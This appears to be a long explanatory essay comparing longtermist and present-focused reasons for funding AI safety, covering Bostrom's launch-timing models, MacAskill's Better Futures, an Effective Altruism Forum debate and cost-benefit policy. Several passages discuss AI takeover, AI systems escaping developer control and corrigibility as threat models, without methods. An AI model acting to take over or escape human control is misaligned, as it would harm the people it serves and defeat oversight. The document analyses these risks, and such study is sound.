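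If every doubling of a field's budget removes the same proportion of its risk, the value of an extra dollar depends on the risk divided by the present budget. With D at 1 billion, expected deaths from AI and nuclear weapons, based on the superforecasters' forecasts, differ by only about 6%, so someone who counts only present lives would do better to fund the field with less money.

Working out which field that is can be difficult. At the last rough estimates, spending on AI safety was probably still in the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The total for nuclear risk depends on whether it includes diplomats and arms inspectors, and the total for pandemics depends on whether it includes ordinary hospitals and vaccine factories. Pandemic work can also absorb far more money than AI safety, as the costs of Shulman and Thornley's package show.

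Climate change is the least neglected of the four risks. Governments and companies invest well over a trillion dollars a year in cutting emissions and adapting to warming, thousands of times the budget of AI safety. On the doubling assumption, an extra dollar for climate would do as much good as one for AI safety only if doubling the climate budget prevented thousands of times as much harm as doubling the AI safety budget. But most of the climate money buys power stations and electric cars, which people want anyway. A donor could still find neglected work within climate policy, such as research on how societies would feed themselves after extreme warming, which might also save lives in a nuclear winter.

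## Which AI dangers does each view put first?

Both the longtermist and catastrophic-risk cases support trying to prevent a rogue AI from taking over or killing everyone, and trying to stop anyone from using AI to kill on a vast scale. They differ on dangers that would kill few people but could shape civilisation for a very long time, such as a stable society that mistreats conscious machines.

| Danger | Harm to people alive now | Harm to the far future | Work it calls for |
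|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, no survivors | Everyone dies | Nearly total, unless the AI systems' own civilisation has value | Research on reliable AI, testing, limits on what AI systems can do |
| AI takeover, with survivors | Many may die, and the rest lose control of their lives | Close to that of extinction, perhaps worse | The same |
| Biological and cyber misuse | Up to billions of deaths | Small if civilisation recovers | Safeguards on AI models, pandemic and cyber defences |
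| Seizure of power by a small group | Perhaps few deaths, but billions lose their freedom | Very large if the regime lasts | Checks on rulers' use of AI, wide control over AI |
| Lock-in of poor values | Little or none | Very large | Temporary treaties, better collective decisions |
| Suffering of digital minds | None to humans | Possibly the largest of all | Research on AI consciousness, legal protection |

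### Takeover and misuse

An AI takeover might not kill everyone, because AI systems whose goals have no value for us might still keep most people alive out of a small amount of kindness. In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, held a debate on extinction and the quality of the future. One commenter on the debate's introductory post, *Announcing*, put the chance that a takeover would kill practically all humans within a century at about one in three.

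Whether AI systems that took over would spare people matters enormously for those alive now. It matters much less for the far future, because the AI systems would control nearly everything beyond Earth either way. The same commenter thought that, from a purely longtermist point of view, a takeover could even be worse than the end of all life on Earth, because if life here ended, aliens might settle this part of the universe and share more of our values than the AI systems would. Nobody can check that guess about aliens. But even without it, a measure that only made a rogue AI more likely to spare people could save billions of lives, which would make it very valuable on the catastrophic-risk case and much less so on the longtermist one.

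The rankings differ more when civilisation can recover. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills 500 million people, after which society rebuilds. In another, a small group uses AI to seize power, kills 10 million people and permanently halves the value of a future with 100 trillion lives. The virus is 50 times as bad if only present deaths count. For a longtermist who gives future lives full weight, the seizure of power is as bad as losing 50 trillion lives, which makes it 100,000 times as bad as the virus. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and power stations for months would also rank far higher on the catastrophic-risk case than on the longtermist one.

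Some longtermists would give recoverable disasters more weight than this. Another commenter on the announcement argued that disasters short of extinction could matter as much as immediate extinction, even to someone who cares only about humanity's very long-term survival. MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) likewise includes preventing such disasters among the ways to improve the far future.

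### Seizure of power and lock-in

Deaths are a poor measure of what people alive now would lose under a global dictatorship. If it took away a tenth of the value of the rest of everyone's life, the total loss to eight billion people would equal the loss from 800 million deaths. That is a greater loss than the virus in the example would cause. A seizure of power can therefore rank very high in the catastrophic-risk case, provided that freedom and wellbeing count as well as survival.

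Brobin's *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (2026) describes several ways that lock-in could happen without a dictator. Countries could sign treaties that AI systems enforce for ever. People could alter their own minds so that they never question a belief, or design their descendants to hold particular values. If the people who did this were content with the result, hardly anyone alive at the time would be worse off, even if later generations could never correct a serious moral mistake.

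The writer Scott Alexander thinks such differences rarely matter in practice. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), he argues that most longtermists expect AI either to end civilisation or to solve its main problems within the next 100 years. They are therefore trying to influence the same events as a thoughtful person who plans only for that century.

In a reply to Alexander, MacAskill doubted that the two groups agree on what to do, and thought any agreement could easily end as more money went into the field or the evidence changed. His main example was a world where researchers succeed in making AI do what its users want, and the users then lock in poor values. He thought a large share of the future's expected value is lost this way. A donor who worries only about takeover and mass death would consider that research a success.

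The difference also affects technical work. MacAskill wants advanced AI to have good values and reflect on them, as well as being "corrigible", meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. According to Brobin, one of MacAskill's reasons is that an AI with good values would be more likely to build a good civilisation if it took over or humanity died out. That would not help anyone the takeover had killed, so someone who counts only people alive now might prefer to put all the effort into keeping AI under human control.

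### Digital minds

If conscious AI systems become common, they could greatly outnumber humans, and their welfare could account for most of the value of the future. Nobody knows whether their lives would go well. Charlie Harrison, a participant in the forum debate, warned that the future could be very bad if people treat digital minds as they now treat livestock.

Two other participants disagreed about how likely this is in the debate's *Discussion Thread*. One argued that farm animals suffer partly because evolution did not design them for farms, whereas companies would design digital workers for their jobs, so the most useful machine might enjoy its work. The other replied that suffering can be an unintended result of how people use a being, and that more computing power or better algorithms need not make a machine happier. The first participant's argument depends on a link between usefulness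 and happiness, and nobody understands consciousness well enough to confirm one.

The catastrophic-risk case usually leaves out the danger that conscious AI systems could suffer, because it counts only humans. But if engineers build such systems within a few decades, they will exist at the same time as people alive now and their children. A person could care about the systems' suffering without giving any weight to the far future, as many people care about farm animals today.

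Work on digital minds could include research into which systems are conscious and laws about what owners may do to them. Political questions would follow, such as whether a being that can copy itself should have a vote for each copy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill said he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

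### The argument of "Better Futures"

MacAskill published *Better Futures* through Forethought, a research organisation, and co-wrote two of its main essays with Fin Moorhouse. *Better Futures* challenges the priority longtermists have given to survival, arguing that humanity could survive and still miss most of the future's potential value.

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, the opening essay, divides the problem in two. Let S be the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or through permanent disempowerment. Let F be the value of the future if humanity does avoid it, as a share of the best future that people could feasibly reach. Then

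expected value = S × F

gain from making survival certain = (1 − S) × F

gain from making a surviving future as good as possible = S × (1 − F)

MacAskill thinks that the chance of survival (S) is above 80%, and that a surviving future would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future (F). If S is 80% and F is 10%, making survival certain would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

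The ratio rises to 361 if S is 95% and F is 5%. But if S is 80% and F is 90%, the ratio falls to 0.44, and survival becomes the larger problem. The quality of the future offers more room for improvement whenever F is lower than S, so the argument depends heavily on whether F is low.

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that very good futures are a narrow target. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and call a future "near-best" if it has at least 90% of that value. One of their arguments is that value may depend on many factors multiplied together, such as who has rights, how many people exist and what makes a life go well. A civilisation that gets ten such factors 90% right would then achieve only about 35% of the value it could have had.

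Another argument is that a society can commit a moral catastrophe without recognising it, as past societies did with slavery. A future civilisation might be peaceful and rich but mistreat digital minds. Or it might make Earth a paradise but leave the rest of the accessible universe empty, which, on the total view, would waste most of the potential value.

People could still reach a narrow target if they aimed at it, but Brobin's account of the third essay gives several reasons to doubt that they will. People's agreement today is largely about things that serve many purposes, such as health and wealth. As technology gives them more power to pursue what they ultimately value, they may find they want very different things. AI advisers could help people reason about ethics, but people might start from different assumptions or not want advice to change their lives.

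Moorhouse and MacAskill see more hope in trade. Groups with different values could each trade what they care about less for what they care about more, so a minority with good values might achieve a great deal. But the same freedom to bargain would let one group threaten to create something another finds terrible. Trade also does little for a minority with no power to begin with.

The fifth essay suggests actions to take now. Some would keep options open by preventing autocracy after human-level AI arrives, delaying claims to resources in space, and putting end dates on international agreements. Others would steer events more directly, through better governance of AI development and legal protection for AI systems that may be conscious. MacAskill says these ideas could turn out to be wrong.

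### Objections to "Better Futures"

MacAskill regards tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) as the strongest objection, and claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark". With S at 80% and F at 10%, adding one percentage point to F is worth eight times as much as adding one to S. Survival work is still the better choice if the same money would raise S by more than eight times as much as F, but no one has good evidence for either number.

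Many participants in the forum debate made the same objection. One asked for examples of work from 20 years ago that aimed specifically at the long-term future and still makes a difference. Research on preventing a single disaster, such as the release of an engineered virus, at least has a clear target, while the effects of a political reform are more likely to fade.

People trying to improve the future might also steer it in the wrong direction. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, is uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond ensuring it exists, because many visions that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would seem bad today. MacAskill's answer is to aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. It would probably have very low existential risk, many competing moral views and careful ways of making large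 decisions. Aiming for viatopia reduces but does not remove the danger of imposing one generation's ideals, because somebody still has to decide which values to give AI systems and whose views count in the large decisions.

Another participant worried that such work can be a contest over fixed resources. If utilitarians secured another 5% of the universe, other groups would have 5% less. People with different values can more easily work together to prevent extinction.

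The argument also has little force for anyone who gives the far future no weight. MacAskill accepts that a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of the best one. People alive now would have no reason to regret such a future for their own sake. He also accepts that special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on survival.

### The forum's debate week

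From 17 to 23 March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum asked its users whether it would do more good to put the next talented person or the next donation towards reducing the chance of "our" extinction or towards raising the value of futures in which "we" survive. Users answered on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement that reducing extinction risk is better.

The organisers defined "our" as referring to all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including AI. If AI systems killed every human and went on to live good lives, this would not count as extinction. Under this definition, most AI safety work no longer counted as preventing extinction and moved to the other side of the question. MacAskill's division differs because it counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive.

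The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with the statement, although he thought existential risk from AI deserved the most attention. He wrote that, under the forum's definition, reducing that risk almost entirely means improving futures in which "we" survive, while literal extinction would come mostly from a future war. William Kiely agreed fairly strongly with the statement, but he ignored the definition because it changed the ordinary meaning of the question. During the week, Tremlett considered changing the definition so that a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value would count as extinction. Since people who wanted to stop an AI takeover could vote on opposite sides, the votes are a poor guide to how they would rank the dangers.

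Supporters of reducing extinction risk mostly argued that the problem is tractable and that a wide range of moral views favour survival. On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that almost everyone already has reason to worry about extinction, while few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future once advanced AI arrives.

Others rejected the choice between the two aims. The user jackva wrote that few projects clearly serve only one. A commenter on the announcement compared the problem to a serious car crash, which is worth avoiding both because it could kill you and because it could leave you much worse off if you survived. Preventing an AI takeover has both benefits. The choice is harder for a donor comparing, for example, vaccines for engineered viruses with research on the legal status of digital minds.

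### Longtermists who focus on suffering

Some longtermists think reducing suffering is much more important than creating happiness. They worry most about "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Examples include a cruel regime that lasts for millions of years and vast numbers of miserable digital minds. These longtermists may consider such outcomes far worse than extinction.

Their reasons differ. Michael St Jules sees no value in ensuring that future beings exist for their own sake, but gives great weight to those who will exist if humanity survives, because there could be so many. John Salter expects the far future to be bad on average if civilisation stays on its present course, so he thinks reducing extinction risk makes things worse.

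Another participant asked Salter why, in that case, he did not work to increase the risk of extinction. Salter answered that this would be hard without breaking good rules such as not lying and not killing people. His answer rules out causing a disaster but gives no reason to prevent one. A suffering-focused longtermist could find a reason in the terror and pain of the eight billion people who would die, but might still spend her own money on reducing the chance of cruel regimes or on protecting digital minds.

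MacAskill also gives suffering extra weight, roughly four to ten times that of happiness. At the upper figure, a future is worth having only if it contains more than ten times as much happiness as suffering. He still leans towards work on making good futures better, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberate or careless cruelty, and because s-risks are hard to reduce. Some s-risk researchers have concluded that they are clueless about which actions would help.

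### Legal and company definitions

The main legal definitions of catastrophic AI risk fit the catastrophic-risk case because they are based on deaths, injuries and financial losses. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers the risk that one of the most advanced AI models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. New York's legislature passed a version of its RAISE Act in June 2025 that required 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

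Companies have used higher figures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. These death tolls are still far below the 10 million that Bostrom and Cirkovic treat as clearly a global catastrophe, which is 200,000 times California's figure of 50.

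These thresholds still cover much of what longtermists fear, since an AI takeover would almost certainly exceed them. A bloodless seizure of power might not, and neither would the suffering of digital minds or a treaty that permanently fixed poor values. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers what a model can do, including manipulating people on a large scale. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, along with loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include serious harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, so a seizure of power through AI could qualify even if nobody died.

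## Could concern for people alive now favour building advanced AI sooner?

Unless medicine improves enormously, nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century. Someone who counts only present people might therefore accept a considerable risk of an AI disaster for a chance that AI would help people live much longer. A longtermist has far less reason to hurry, because most future people would lose nothing if advanced AI arrived fifty years later. This is probably the biggest practical difference between the two views.

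*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, already included the point that the person-affecting perspective "favors speed", because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century. In his 2022 reply to *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill warned that stressing how much AI matters to the present generation could backfire. People might notice how good safe AI would be for them, judge the risk small by comparison and become "AI-accelerationists", which he thought was already common in Silicon Valley.

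### Where the 97% figure comes from

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out when people alive now should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. He says building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

His simplest model offers two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises average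 life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

Average life expectancy therefore breaks even at a risk of 97%. Bostrom has since told critics that calling this an acceptable risk would be highly misleading, because the model leaves out how people share the gains and whether a person's thousandth year of life is worth as much as their next one. The misreading is understandable, since he titled the table of these results "Acceptable AI-risk". He also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

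The figure depends heavily on the 1,400-year lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. But even if a successful launch had only a 1% chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise changed nothing, the break-even risk would still be 25%.

### How long to wait

Waiting could make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's next model assumes that safety work lowers the risk by the same proportion every year. His formula for the best date amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

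(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch (1 in 40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year.

If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should wait until it reaches about 19%. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes 9.4 years. If the risk halves every year, they should wait until it reaches 3.4%, which takes 3.9 years. If it falls by 1% a year, they should launch once it is 69% or lower, so people facing a 50% risk should launch at once. An early launch is therefore favoured when progress is slow, because waiting achieves little, and also when it is fast, because the risk soon falls far enough.

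Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. A pure time preference of 3% a year favours waiting, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. Assuming that life after a launch is twice as good favours speed. Adding diminishing value favours caution again, because ten extra years are then worth more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390.

Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The break-even risks follow from Bostrom's formulas, and the waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

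| Assumptions | Break-even risk if AI never gets safer | Wait if risk is 20% and falls 10% a year | Wait if risk is 50% and falls 10% a year | Wait if risk is 50% and falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
| 3% time preference | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | none | 6.7 years | none |
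| Diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Time preference alone more than halves the break-even risk. A better life after the launch raises the acceptable risk only so far, because waiting also improves the chance of getting that life. With a 3% time preference and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should never launch at a risk above 34%, however good the result would be.

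These models overstate how many people would die during a short wait. At a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death, about 200 million of the 8 billion people alive would die in the first year. The actual number is lower because most people die late in life. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. With 0.8% in the basic formula, a catastrophic risk from AI that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year justifies a wait of about 11 years instead of 8 months. The best wait is somewhat shorter because the people waiting grow older, but it still lasts years.

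### Priority to the worst off

The best launch date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for safer AI, while an 85-year-old probably doesn't. Poor and unhappy people also have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom concludes that a prioritarian policy, which gives extra weight to the worst off, would favour an earlier launch than a policy that weighs everyone equally.

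Bostrom considers the view that a life is complete at about 70. Old people would then have little to gain and the young would have most to lose from a disaster, so the best launch date would be significantly later. He rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but the patients were not deciding whether to risk other people's lives.

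### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may speed up once human-level AI exists. Researchers can study only weaker systems until then, but afterwards they can test human-level AI itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then a long slowdown.

A month of waiting therefore makes the most difference after developers have built the system and before they deploy it widely. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to slow down before full deployment. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is worth speeding up the earlier research to reach the stage of rapid safety progress sooner.

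Another model adds safety tests. Nobody knows at first whether the system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. As Bostrom notes, testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

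That condition is the strategy's main weakness. Bostrom thinks a pause by the leading developer has the fewest side effects, but it ends when a rival catches up, and he estimates the current lead at a few months. Companies that race to develop a system may have no time left to pause before deploying it. The strategy also assumes that a system can do little harm before deployment, which would be false if it escaped control during testing.

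Bostrom gives more space to how a government or international pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might be less willing to pause later. Work could move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced in a sudden leap once it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent, which on his assumptions would deprive everyone alive of their chance of a much longer life.

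### How long a longtermist would wait

Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety before speed in settling space can also be stated in terms of acceptable delay. If humanity's future would last a billion years at a constant value, raising the chance of securing it by one percentage point is worth about as much as 10 million years of that future. A longtermist could therefore accept a delay of nearly 10 million years in exchange for that increase.

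She still has one reason to hurry, which is that something else might destroy humanity during the wait. On Ord's estimates, existential risks other than AI come to about 7% a century, or 0.07% a year. If safe AI would end those risks, she should launch once the risk from AI has fallen to h ÷ (h + r), where h is the 0.07% annual risk. If safe AI would leave them unchanged, she has even less reason to hurry.

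| Risk from AI now | Yearly fall in the risk | Wait on Bostrom's basic model | Wait for a longtermist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 32 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 41 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | about 200 years |

The two columns differ because one counts every death during the wait as a loss, while the other counts only the risk of human extinction.

Clancy found a similar split over scientific research in general, which improves health and income but may also bring engineered pandemics sooner. If there is no risk to civilisation itself, the benefits of faster science outweigh the harms on the tournament's forecasts. If extinction is possible, the answer depends on how much the future is worth. In one version of Clancy's model, using the specialists' forecasts, faster science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Using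 the superforecasters' much lower forecasts, the future would have to be worth vastly more for the harms to outweigh the benefits.

### Wealth as a reason for speed

AI might speed up economic growth as well as lengthen lives. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. In his model, a planner decides how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Bostrom notes that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

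In a simple version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction, and a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in it. The planner should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth from another year of AI would then be worth no more than the expected loss of life. In the table, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, as in the Ramsey rule.

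| η | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2.4% |

When η is 2 or 3, people who are already comfortable gain little from becoming richer, so they should accept little risk to get richer. Growiec and Prettner's model of an AI takeover was just as sensitive to η.

The tolerable risk rises greatly when Jones assumes that AI also reduces death rates, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. If launching advanced AI doubled average remaining life from 40 to 80 years, the break-even risk on Bostrom's simplest model would be 50%, even for someone who had no use for more money. The case for speed therefore depends mainly on medical progress. A person who expects AI to make people rich but not long-lived should accept very little risk, unless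 extra wealth loses its value unusually slowly.

### Would people accept the gamble?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that most people do not want what Bostrom's models assume they want. He imagines asking an ordinary person what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and expects her to find the question absurd and refuse even a 1% risk. He has no survey to support this guess. If advocates of speed reply that people misunderstand their own interests, he answers that gambling with their lives on those grounds is a kind of paternalism he cannot support.

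Häggström also points out that Bostrom does not discuss consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but a company that launches superintelligence exposes everyone to the risks, whether or not they agreed. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

A launch can also break even on average while leaving most people much worse off. Suppose that success would give one person in ten a 1,400-year life and leave everyone else's life expectancy at 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would be 77%. At that risk, launching would cut life expectancy for nine people in ten from 40 years to 9.

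Bostrom's arithmetic also gives the same answer for a 97% chance that everyone dies and for the certain death of 97% of people. As one critic told him, nobody would accept the certain deaths. The gamble is arguably even worse for anyone who cares at all about later generations, because it would probably leave no survivors to have children. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and would leave people with very unequal lives. These are reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they do not make the gamble attractive.

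People also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want to delay AI for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want it sooner for their parents' sake. The wish for humanity to survive does not cancel out, because hardly anyone has the opposite wish. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as the rest of her own life, and that humanity would survive without AI. With a 3% time preference, the break-even risk falls from 44% to 28%. With no time preference, it falls only from 97% to 94%, because 1,400 years counted at full value still outweigh a wish of this strength.

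Bostrom has replied that he would not defend this way of counting as correct, or endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one voice in a "moral parliament", and says that governments already care much more about present citizens than about the far future. Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion, and fears that policymakers will take the conclusion literally. The disclaimers are explicit, but Bostrom states the surgery comparison without them, and it works only for someone who gives almost no weight to what happens after the patient dies.

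### Longer lives without superintelligence

Medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of less capable AI. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, raising the average remaining life from 40 to 200 years would increase the wait justified by the basic formula from 8 months to about 16 years.

Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing could delay the best launch date considerably, and has said that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to reduce the harm of waiting. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They would then decline less over a 50-year wait for safer AI than people now do in 10 years. But he doubts that such gains will come quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people.

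Critics objected that he gives no estimate of how likely these advances are, although the argument depends on superintelligence being the only way to escape an early death. The same delays could slow the benefits of superintelligence, unless it found a way around trials or made them much faster. His models also treat death as the worst result. If a failed launch might instead leave people alive under a cruel regime, the break-even risk would be lower.

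### When concern for the present supports caution

Including the next few generations, as the catastrophic-risk case does, hardly affects the choice between launching advanced AI now and never launching it, because a child born later could lose about 73 years of life but gain 1,400. But including them favours a longer wait, because children born during the wait would face a lower risk at launch and would lose nothing from the delay if the launch came while they were young.

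Caution makes most sense if waiting makes AI much safer. On Bostrom's basic model, people facing a 50% risk that halves every year should wait almost four years for their own sake. Caution also makes sense if the likely gain in lifespan is modest. If a launch would add 20 years to the average life, and people discount the future at 3% a year, launching benefits them only if the risk is below 15%, even if waiting wouldn't make AI safer.

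Under any of these models, people who expect very long lives have little reason to wait if they think the risk is about 1%, unless safety research is extraordinarily fast. They may also prefer to launch soon if they think the risk is high but that research will hardly reduce it. People with either view are unlikely to support a campaign to delay AI by several decades, even if they would support a pause of a year or two before deployment.

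People alive now still have strong reasons to fund AI safety. If a successful launch would give people 1,400 more years, cutting its risk by one percentage point is worth 14 years of life to the average person, compared with less than five months if they have only 40 years to lose. Faster safety research would also bring the best launch date forward. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years when the risk falls by 10% a year and 3.9 years when it falls by 50% a year.

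## Which case should governments, funders and campaigners make?

People who agree that AI safety deserves more money may still disagree about which reasons to give for it. Governments have to justify their spending to taxpayers, campaigners have to get strangers to listen, and funders have to choose between projects that rank differently under the longtermist and catastrophic-risk cases.

### Why a democracy could not adopt strong longtermism

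Shulman and Thornley want governments to set their catastrophe policy by cost-benefit analysis. They contrast this with a strong longtermist policy, under which a government would treat the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss and sacrifice a great deal for a tiny cut in existential risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology with even a very small risk, or build underground colonies whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Its citizens might also miss out on new cures because of very cautious regulation.

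Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and maintain it. Policies based on cost-benefit analysis rarely require citizens to pay much more than is in their own interests, and US agencies have had to use this analysis for major regulations since the Reagan administration.

Even a policy that benefits nearly everyone needs somebody to campaign for it. A safer world is in most people's interest, but a person who works for one bears much of the burden and gets only a tiny part of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists are well suited to this work because longtermists care about later generations as well as the present one.

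### Would cost-benefit analysis leave much risk behind?

Shulman and Thornley also claim that a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. They argue that the best projects for saving lives soon are mostly also the best for preventing extinction, and that further spending achieves much less.

We can test this with their example of an engineered pathogen. Safer research lowers a 1% existential risk by 0.5 percentage points, and early detection then lowers it by another 0.25 points. If a government paid for the research but found detection too expensive, it would achieve two-thirds of the risk reduction that a strong longtermist government would achieve with both, which is well short of "almost as much".

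But a government that followed cost-benefit analysis would probably pay for both. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to the United States, so cutting it by 0.25 points is worth about $1.6 trillion. The detection network they have in mind would cost roughly $120 billion over a decade. The two policies differ only over projects that are very expensive for what they achieve, or that do little for people alive today.

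The remaining gap could still matter a great deal to a longtermist. If the stronger policy lowered the risk by a further 0.01 percentage points, and 100 trillion future lives were at stake, it would save 10 billion more lives in expectation. A better reason for her to support the cost-benefit policy is that no democracy will adopt the stronger one.

### Paying for the far future

Some projects, such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation after a disaster, fail an ordinary cost-benefit test no matter how well they work, because they save few people alive today. Shulman and Thornley call these "pure longtermist goods".

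Shulman and Thornley propose to fund measures for the far future, such as refuges, through altruistic willingness to pay, the amount that citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argued in 2017 that cost-benefit analysis should include these amounts, and there are precedents. For example, the US Department of Justice has counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If 330 million Americans would each pay $5 a year for the far future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

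One objection is that people who care about others care about the costs those others bear as well as the benefits they receive, so the two should cancel out. Shulman and Thornley answer that future generations will not have to pay for the refuges. Another objection is that charities, rather than governments, should act on people's moral commitments. But some citizens will contribute only if they know that others are contributing too, and a government can guarantee that.

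The $5 is an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure. Governments could use the same method to fund AI work that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out, such as research on whether digital minds can suffer, but only if citizens wanted to pay for it.

### Ord's reply

Ord welcomes the cost-benefit work but thinks Shulman and Thornley present too stark a choice. A person can think that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still want to limit what a government may force its citizens to give up. Many people who think foreigners matter equally already accept such limits. Ord proposes raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, with 1% of world output as a possible long-term target. Thornley replied that such moral arguments do little to help officials decide how much risk a project must remove for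 each $1 billion it costs.

Ord also denies that arguing on behalf of future people is undemocratic. Voters elect politicians partly to lead, and people now admire leaders who moved ahead of public opinion, for example on slavery. Thornley agrees that advocates may argue on future people's behalf. He objects only to governments imposing burdens far greater than citizens would willingly bear.

Their disagreement over the numbers is harder to settle. Britain has a fifth of America's population, and Ord thinks its government values a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure. The same package would therefore be worth about one twenty-fifth as much to Britain. He also argues that even in the United States, a package that only just passes a cost-benefit test on average must contain parts that fail it. Thornley answers that the American inputs were deliberately cautious and that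 countries can share the cost, as they did under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Ord points out that international agreements are hard to reach, even when they would benefit everyone.

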